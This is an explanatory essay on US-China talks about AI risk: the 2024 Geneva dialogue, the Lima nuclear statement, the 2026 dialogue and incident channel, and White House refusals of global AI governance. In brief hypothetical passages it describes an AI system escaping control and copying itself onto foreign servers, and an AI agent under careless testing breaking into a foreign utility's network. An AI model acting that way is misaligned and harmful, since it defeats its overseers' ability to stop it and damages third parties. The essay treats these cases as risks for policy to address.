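# US-China talks on AI risks and the White House position on global AI governance

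## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since May 2026 their governments have been working out how to talk to each other about its dangers. On 13 May 2026, President Donald Trump landed in Beijing for a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The same day in Washington, Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. US officials had a much smaller plan. Before the delegation left, they said they would explore a new channel for regular discussions with China about AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). It was not publicly known whether the White House would accept a body like the one Lehane described.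 Its officials had earlier indicated that they would reject global governance of AI, though they might have viewed a US-led body differently. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The regular channel was established, at least on paper. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch talks between their governments, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September they added a channel for AI incidents. Nothing came of the worldwide body, and Trump has since publicly attacked the idea. But several other arrangements are possible between two-government talks and a worldwide body, and rejecting the worldwide body leaves much undecided about them. Which of these arrangements will the Trump administration accept with China? And would it ever join a worldwide body that includes China?

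### Who speaks for each side

Trump and Xi settle the large questions in person. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, expected the Beijing summit to be the first of four meetings between them in 2026. Trump treats AI as a race that one country "wins", and argues stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. Xi has pressed for safeguards. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi urged keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs.

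Below them, the work has gone to finance and trade officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed AI talks by early May. Beijing had not yet designated a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had been the Chinese official involved until then, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. In economic talks, Bessent usually faces Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two held a video call of more than an hour in July to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent's account of the call in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) covers rare earths, farm products and two new boards for trade and investment. Having finance officials run the AI talks is convenient because they already meet,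 but it probably also means that a dispute over tariffs or minerals can stall the talks.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) counted the memo among several hostile moves around the May meeting, so the White House was accusing China of theft while preparing to propose regular talks.

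### Frontier models, open weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments watch these models because new dangers tend to appear in them first. In May 2026, officials were focused on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos could pose a worldwide cyber risk had disrupted AI policy making in the White House.

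A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", whose values are set during training. Most American developers keep the weights of their frontier models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model and alter it, including by stripping out its safety training. (Newspapers often use the looser term "open-source".) China is pursuing wide adoption of cheap open-weight models, and American companies have begun to use them, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models of its own to counter them. Nobody can recall published weights, so a later agreement could not withdraw models already released. Limits on releasing weights would currently affect Chinese developers more,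 while limits on training the very largest models would affect American developers more.

Export controls are US rules that restrict China's ability to buy or access advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment. Frontier models need enormous numbers of these chips, so the controls are Washington's main way to influence how fast Chinese AI advances. CSIS saw Beijing's conduct at the May summit partly as an effort to forestall new controls. American companies also complain that Chinese developers train rival systems on the outputs of American models, at a fraction of the cost and with fewer guardrails. China responds that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry".

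Some people want both chip restrictions and cooperation with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the United States should keep restricting chips to slow China down, but that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering". China would understandably dislike an offer to cooperate that comes with a plan to hold it back.

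### Dangers that cross borders

The regular meetings that officials were planning in May would have covered autonomous weapons, unexpected behavior in AI models, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, according to The Decoder. Cyberattacks belong on the same list because much the same software runs in both countries, so a flaw that an AI system finds in an American hospital's network probably exists in a Chinese one too. Non-state groups worry both governments because a capable model could give a small group technical help it could not otherwise get with a biological or chemical weapon, and a pathogen would not stay in the country where it was released.

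Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop or correct the system. If such a system copied itself onto servers abroad, another government would soon have to deal with it.

The last danger is an accident that looks like an attack. For example, an American company might test an AI agent carelessly, and the agent might break into a Chinese power utility's network. Investigators in Beijing would trace the intrusion to American servers and might be unable to tell that nobody had ordered it. A prompt warning from Washington would then be very useful, if Beijing believed it.

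It is hard to say how seriously Trump takes AI risks. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he likened warnings of AI disaster to a "hoax" but also said of AI that "we have to be careful" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026).

### From talks to a worldwide body

Governments that want to do something together about these dangers have roughly six kinds of arrangement to choose from, here in order of commitment:

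1. Recurring talks. Officials meet on a schedule to discuss risks and benefits. An example is the dialogue that the White House announced in September 2026 and that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
2. Incident notification. Each government undertakes to warn the other when something serious goes wrong with an AI system. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents on 26 September, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
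3. Exchange of testing practice. Specialists compare how they check models for dangerous abilities. Lehane suggested linking CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, with the AI safety institutes of other countries.
4. A non-binding declaration. Leaders affirm a principle, with no legal duty behind it. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
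5. Binding rules. States take on legal duties by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop or stockpile germ weapons, though it has no inspectors to check.
6. A standing body with powers to inspect. A permanent organization with its own staff verifies what states do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material.

Commitment grows down this list. A government's willingness need not shrink at the same rate, because each arrangement asks for something different.

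Talks take officials' time, and either side can walk out, but they still have opponents in Washington. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and said a channel would likely involve the theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach because, he said, the two leading innovators need to discuss the "parameters" of some international agreement.

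Incident notification requires a government to admit to its rival that one of its companies has lost control of an AI system, possibly before the vulnerability is fixed. In return, it can expect the same warning from the rival, which will also be more likely to treat an accident as an accident. If each government decides for itself which incidents are serious, it can easily promise to report them and then report too little.

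An exchange of testing practices may be harder to agree on, even though it sounds more innocent. Explaining how you test whether a model can break into a bank reveals some of what you know about breaking into banks. General methods reveal much less, so specialists could start with those. But an administration whose science adviser accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI will look closely at anything that brings American and Chinese testers together.

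The White House does not sign declarations freely, even when they require almost nothing of it. In February 2025 the Trump administration declined to sign the nonbinding declaration of the Paris AI summit. I think the worry is that such a text could become the starting point for a stricter one, which gives a government that would object to the stricter text a reason not to sign the first. A spoken understanding between two leaders carries less of that risk. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

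Competition makes binding rules hard to agree on. A country that believes it is ahead does not want a limit that gives up its lead, and a country that is behind does not want one that keeps it there. Each would also need a way to tell whether the other was complying, and data centers look much alike from outside, whatever runs in them. Inspectors could help, but only by entering the laboratories and data centers where companies keep the secrets that both governments most want to protect. Inspections would therefore ease the fear of cheating but increase the fear of theft, which seems to be the main reason that binding rules, the last step on the list, are so much harder to achieve than the others.

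People who favor an inspection body answer that rivals have managed it before. The IAEA, set up in 1957, operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in reporting a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This is a fair point about rivalry, but it is less helpful in practice because a model, unlike the uranium that inspectors can weigh and seal, is a file that someone can copy.

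Global AI governance means rules, standards or institutions for AI, binding or not, that are meant to apply to all or most countries. How many countries an agreement covers is separate from how much it commits them to do. Two governments can make a strong commitment on their own, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they signed a missile treaty that let each inspect the other's sites, while a text signed by a hundred governments may bind none of them. So we can't infer from the White House's rejection of global AI governance how far it would go with China alone.

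Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected little depth from the September summit. According to ABC News, Sacks thought that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

Trump announced in the UN speech that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On 29 September he signed an executive order making the change. The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory executive branch documents. It leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition for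 Congress to consider.

Until Congress adopts a definition of super intelligence (SI), the term means what US law already meant by AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans define. This includes spam filters. Researchers and companies already used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and Walker found it unclear whether Trump intended that meaning. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore does not imply that Washington and Beijing are negotiating specifically about machines smarter than people, though a reader could easily suppose so.

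Governments have not adopted the term "superintelligence" consistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department's page for a single program uses both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, but China calls its talks with the United States the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

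### Timeline

- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their first official AI talks, in Geneva.
- 6 May 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are weighing new official talks.
- 13 May 2026: Lehane says that OpenAI would support a US-led worldwide body that includes China.
- 14–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to launch government talks on AI.
- 1 July 2026: Altman proposes a US-led international forum for AI in the Financial Times.
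- July 2026: China launches the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- 22 September 2026: Trump rejects a "globalist scheme" to control AI at the United Nations.
- 24–26 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree on the dialogue and the incident channel.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the order that renames AI.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

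## The first official AI talks, Geneva 2024

Before Trump and Xi agreed to talks in 2026, Joe Biden had made a similar agreement with Xi. The two met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI, which led to only one meeting.

The two governments' readouts, or official accounts, of the Woodside summit already differed on what the AI talks would cover. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) had one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed the talks under "dialogue and cooperation", beside a working group on illegal drugs, and did not tie them to risk.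 The ministry also reported Xi's complaint that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China and holding back its technology. Washington had therefore agreed to discuss AI's dangers, while Beijing, whose main grievance about AI was chips, had agreed only to discuss AI in general. Neither readout gave a date or agenda for the talks, or named an agency to run them.

### One day in Geneva

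Six months of preparation did not close that gap. Shortly before the meeting, a US official told reporters that the talks would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official did plan to raise China's own conduct, saying that its rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined US and allied security. China's foreign ministry announced a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room to discuss chips. A US official had said there would be no particular deliverables and probably no joint statement, as Han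 (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*.

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. His delegation included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full.

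Afterward, each government reported that it had explained its approach to AI risk and complained about the other's conduct. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the US side raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but gives no example. The Chinese side protested against US "restrictions and repression", according to the official English version in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). China also argued for a worldwide framework for AI with the United Nations as the main channel, the kind of global governance that the Trump administration would later reject.

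Neither government announced an agreement, a working group or a date for another meeting. The Americans affirmed a need for open lines of communication. The Chinese readout included one modest point of agreement, that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

### Who Beijing sent

American accounts of what went wrong focus on the Chinese delegation. Rush Doshi, a former US official who led the negotiations according to The Decoder, said that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, and that this limited what the talks could accomplish. (The official readouts name Chhabra and Center as the heads of the US delegation, so Doshi's role was presumably in the wider diplomacy.) Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, is harsher in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writing that American experts outlined the greatest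 shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes more neutrally that the two sides had come expecting different conversations.

China's delegation included its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, which are about as close to technical agencies as the Chinese government has. Doshi's complaint therefore fits the delegation's leadership better than its membership. It may still be right about the membership too, since the readout names only agencies, and a ministry can send a specialist or a note-taker. The American leaders weren't scientists either, but as an article for Project Syndicate pointed out, Chhabra and Center worked mainly on policy for emerging technologies, whereas Yang's job was relations with a region. Each government seems to have picked people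 who fitted its view of the meeting, which Washington saw mainly as a technology issue and Beijing as part of its relationship with the US.

### The Chinese complaint

Before the talks began, the United States had ruled out negotiating over its chip restrictions, which Beijing considered the most important issue. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules a month before Woodside. No other US policy on AI affected China as much. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the talks should cover American concerns about Chinese behavior but leave no room to negotiate over the restrictions.

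Chinese leaders kept pressing the point after Geneva. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited China in August 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that one country's security should not rest on the insecurity of others, and that national security needs clear boundaries, above all in economic matters. Wang urged Washington to end its "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024).

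Chinese scholars mainly blame American obstacles for the stalled dialogue. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) lists political fragmentation in the United States, a hardline consensus on China, and disagreements among US agencies as constraints that may further limit what the dialogue can achieve. Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, wrote in May 2026 that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports on equal terms, but would not be "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects this and other Chinese views from the time of the Beijing summit.

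Sullivan defended the export controls, arguing that they covered only high-end chips and chip-making equipment with national security uses, a very small fraction of trade with China. Loosening them in return for Chinese safety commitments, a deal known as "chips for safety", would have rewarded Beijing for reducing dangers that it says it shares. Singer, who favors talks, says the United States rejected that deal in 2024 and should reject it again. But rejecting the deal does not resolve China's complaint about the controls, and nobody at Geneva had worked out how to handle it. The Americans could, for example, have set up a separate forum for chips so that the two sides did not have to deal with the complaint at the safety meeting.

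### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the two governments agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both governments' readouts, which word this phrase identically. The phrase does not mention AI, but it appears among the remarks on AI in both texts. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, made the link explicit with the words "human control, instead of AI".

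The statement is non-binding, and each government published it in its own readout. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call it a mutual declaration rather than a formal agreement. In their view, neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, since each already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and the negotiators bargained only over when and where to announce it. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms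 control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the steps that lead up to it. It does not restrict AI in early warning, which detects an attack, or in decision support, which sorts information and proposes options. For example, an AI system could conclude from satellite and radar data that missiles are on the way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide could accept it. This would be consistent with the statement because a human made the decision, even though the AI may have determined the outcome. The statement also does not define "human control", so it does not settle how much time or independent information the human must have.

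Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He has proposed building on the Lima wording with more detailed limits.

The shared wording also leaves out conventional weapons. The American readout has a line in which both leaders stress developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout has neither this line nor the American language about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety. When a point appears in only one readout, it is safer to treat it as something one side wanted on record than as something both accepted.

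The statement also has no provision for verification, and a workable one is hard to design. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while counting algorithms, or working out everything a given algorithm can do, is much harder. An inspector would have to examine the software inside another country's nuclear command system, which any nuclear power would be very reluctant to allow.

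This one phrase took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to disagree openly with Russia to accept the phrase. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China had declined to sign a declaration at a conference in Seoul two months before the Lima meeting. When a journalist in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said that was a question for the Chinese.

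It is doubtful that the Geneva dialogue produced the Lima statement, although the newsletter on Chinese expert views credits it with doing so. If the negotiation lasted more than a year, it was under way by about the time of the Woodside summit. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) also reports that the US was already urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons before the delegations met in Geneva. Sullivan does say that both sides in Geneva identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. The Lima statement more likely came about because senior officials had only one sentence to settle and a summit where their leaders could announce it. The sentence also required neither country to give up a capability it wanted.

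### Why no second round followed

Wang and Sullivan discussed further talks in August 2024. According to the Chinese readout, they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but not a second round. Biden's term ended in January 2025 with no second round scheduled.

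A week after Geneva, the Singapore institute RSIS (2024) warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether, and in Lima Sullivan said that the incoming team had given no assurances. After Trump took office, the second round did not go ahead, according to the Fudan paper. The paper adds that when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, the two sides named AI as a promising area for cooperation. But the next official AI talks did not take place until September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

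Trump's return explains only part of the gap. The Biden administration wanted to keep talking, but there was no second round in the eight months between Geneva and the end of Biden's term. The dispute over chips is one plausible reason. Another is that the officials had no task to return to, because Geneva had produced no document to revise and no test results to compare.

McGuire would say that better organization could not have saved the dialogue, because Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, and would bargain seriously only if it were further behind. On this view, even a Chinese delegation full of engineers would have talked about chips. Singer is more hopeful, noting that China has since invested more in safety research and that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks. One meeting cannot settle which of them is right. The Lima statement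 is some evidence against the strongest form of McGuire's view, since China agreed to it without any relief from chip export controls, though it gave up very little.

Some of the failure was avoidable even if McGuire is right about Beijing's motives. Without a common mandate, each side could raise its own grievance and still claim to be on topic. Diplomats can negotiate a declaration of principle on their own, but they need technical staff to compare ways of testing a dangerous model, so MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to pair senior officials with specialists. Sun and Zhang were already asking for a regular, lasting channel in June 2024, in *中美人工智能领域合作的机遇与挑战*, an essay on the opportunities and challenges of cooperation. If a second round had been scheduled, the Trump administration could still have avoided it, but only by cancelling, and Beijing could have asked why.

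## The White House refusals of global AI governance, 2025–2026

In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials argued for a worldwide AI framework with the United Nations as its main channel. Trump administration officials have publicly rejected that idea since 2025. At different times they have objected to heavy regulation, to "centralized control" by international bodies, to a UN panel of scientists and, most recently, to "any form of robust regulation". These differences affect the options for dealing with China, because a government that objects only to central control could still sign a treaty with Beijing, but objecting to every international forum would leave it little except private talks.

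### Paris and New York, 2025

On 11 February 2025 in Paris, at the third in a series of international AI summits, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). He objected to excessive regulation, above all European rules for American technology companies. But he asked for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and did not reject international rules as such.

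America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, set a policy of staying in international bodies and trying to change their approach to AI. The plan says that the UN, the G7, the G20 and other bodies have produced too many proposals for "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape some of the standards. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in such bodies to argue for approaches that favor innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

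Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was much blunter two months later, at a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate, records Secretary-General António Guterres asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a legally binding ban, by the following year, on weapons that kill without human control. Kratsios replied that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

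Taken literally, he was refusing action by international bodies, not agreements between governments. A deal between two presidents would fit the path to a good future that he described in the same speech, which lay in the freedom of citizens, "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations rather than in bureaucratic management.

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted a change of tone from earlier American statements. In March 2024 the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all 193 members supported.

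On 27 October 2025, American diplomats repeated Kratsios's sentence almost word for word to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they also called efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive, but said it was important for UN members to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. They were apparently willing to discuss hacking at the UN but not AI, although the two subjects increasingly overlap.

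### New Delhi to Shenzhen, 2026

At the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had dropped the earlier wording about international bodies and now rejected worldwide governance of any kind. He said AI governance "must be local" and told the assembled governments that serving their people did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This argument leaves little room for any agreement, since a non-binding one could be called symbolic and a binding one a sacrifice of self-determination. He also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The full text is in Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

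Kratsios spent much of the speech promoting American AI exports. He offered export financing, a program to include foreign companies in American technology packages, and a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to help developing countries use AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described his theme as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Kratsios used "sovereignty" to mean that a country owns and runs the best available systems at home, usually American ones, without trying to build everything itself.

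The administration wants other countries to follow the American approach to AI rather than each go its own way. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports aims to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. Kratsios said in New Delhi that Washington was not "imposing global standards", but a country that buys American chips, cloud services and models will also take on many American rules.

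The administration has also formed Pax Silica, a US-led partnership of friendly countries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. India signed the partnership's declaration at the New Delhi summit, along with a joint pledge with the United States to be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to the Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

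At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and should stop trying to build every layer of the technology domestically. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, speaking later, went further and attacked worldwide bodies. He wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and in WAICO, the organization that China was about to launch. He also said that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative, as Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

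On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He did not name a treaty or an organization, but his most likely target was a recent appeal by the leaders of more than 20 countries for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed it, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Trump also promised that America would win the AI race, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*. The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. By the end of that week, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in their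 position.

The latest and most broadly worded refusal came on 19 November 2026, when Trump addressed the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes China, in Shenzhen. He said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Taken literally, that covers American law too, and it contradicts Kratsios, who had told the New Delhi summit that rules for particular sectors and uses help adoption. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the remark as being about worldwide rules, which is probably right given his audience. In any case, a spoken remark by Trump is weaker evidence of settled policy than a position that American diplomats have repeated for a year.

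### Votes and signatures

Speeches cost little, so it helps to look at what the United States did when other governments put a text in front of it.

| Date | Text or decision | US position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Did not sign |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Voted against |
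| February 2026 | Delhi Declaration | Signed |
| June 2026 | Declaration on AI Opportunity | Proposed it |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. American diplomats were willing to vote alone that morning, but they did not force a vote on the AI bodies.

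When the Assembly appointed the panel's members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

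The panel that the United States voted against cannot regulate anything. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report summarizing existing research. The US delegate limited her objection to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether Washington could accept a different one.

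In the same month, the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, along with 91 countries and international organizations, including China, the European Union and the other members of the G7. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings sees the signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. The signature also shows that the administration does not avoid every declaration for fear that a stricter one will follow.

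The United States signed the Delhi declaration but not the Paris statement, probably because of both the subject and the host. Neither text was binding. The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and listed better coordination of international governance among its priorities. The Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the technology and its benefits, although it also calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational". Washington was also courting India for Pax Silica at the Delhi summit, so refusing to sign the host's declaration would have been awkward.

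### The offer on biological weapons

An offer from Trump himself is the hardest case to reconcile with these refusals. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. In the same speech he asked "What is the purpose of the United Nations?" and complained that it only writes strongly worded letters, according to UN News' *US President Trump criticizes UN, NATO and climate 'hoax'* (2025).

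The offer addressed the convention's lack of inspectors. Governments had spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials argued that the system would fail to catch cheating and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories. Biology is hard to inspect because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. Trump did not explain how his AI system would work, but such a system might help by searching trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for patterns that a human team would miss.

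Any version of the system Trump offered would be awkward for an administration that rejects international bodies. Someone has to decide which data go into the system, who may examine the model, and what happens when it flags a laboratory in Russia or the United States. China and Russia would be unlikely to accept the findings of a model that Washington had built and ran alone. A system that everyone trusts therefore needs a shared institution, or at least shared procedures, which would bring Trump's offer close to what Kratsios refused a day later.

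The two positions can be reconciled, because Trump's offer would use AI to enforce an existing treaty on biological weapons, while global AI governance would control AI itself. The offer would not restrict any American AI company. American diplomats kept the general idea in October 2025, when they said that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements" and that compliance with such agreements was essential. The administration therefore accepts that binding treaties can serve American security. It was willing to propose a system to enforce one that China has joined, but it resists extending that logic to AI.

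A smaller exception is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It dropped "safety" from its name but still convenes an international network of AI safety institutes, as Brookings notes. This is ongoing multilateral work on AI risk, though specialists carry it out and few people hear of it.

### The argument and the replies

White House officials have made most of their case in speeches, but have not set out all of it in one place. They argue that global rules would slow innovation, that rivals can steer the bodies that write the rules, and that national law is enough. They also assume that rules bind the leading country most, though they imply this more often than they state it.

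The American argument against global governance is easier to accept if the danger from AI is small. Kratsios told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation and an obstacle to progress, and CSIS links the refusal of global governance to that skepticism. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that researchers do not know how to make AI systems that will always follow instructions. He urged governments to plan for a loss of control even if its probability is small. A government that shared Bengio's view could accept every premise of the American argument and still want worldwide rules, because it would consider their drawbacks acceptable.

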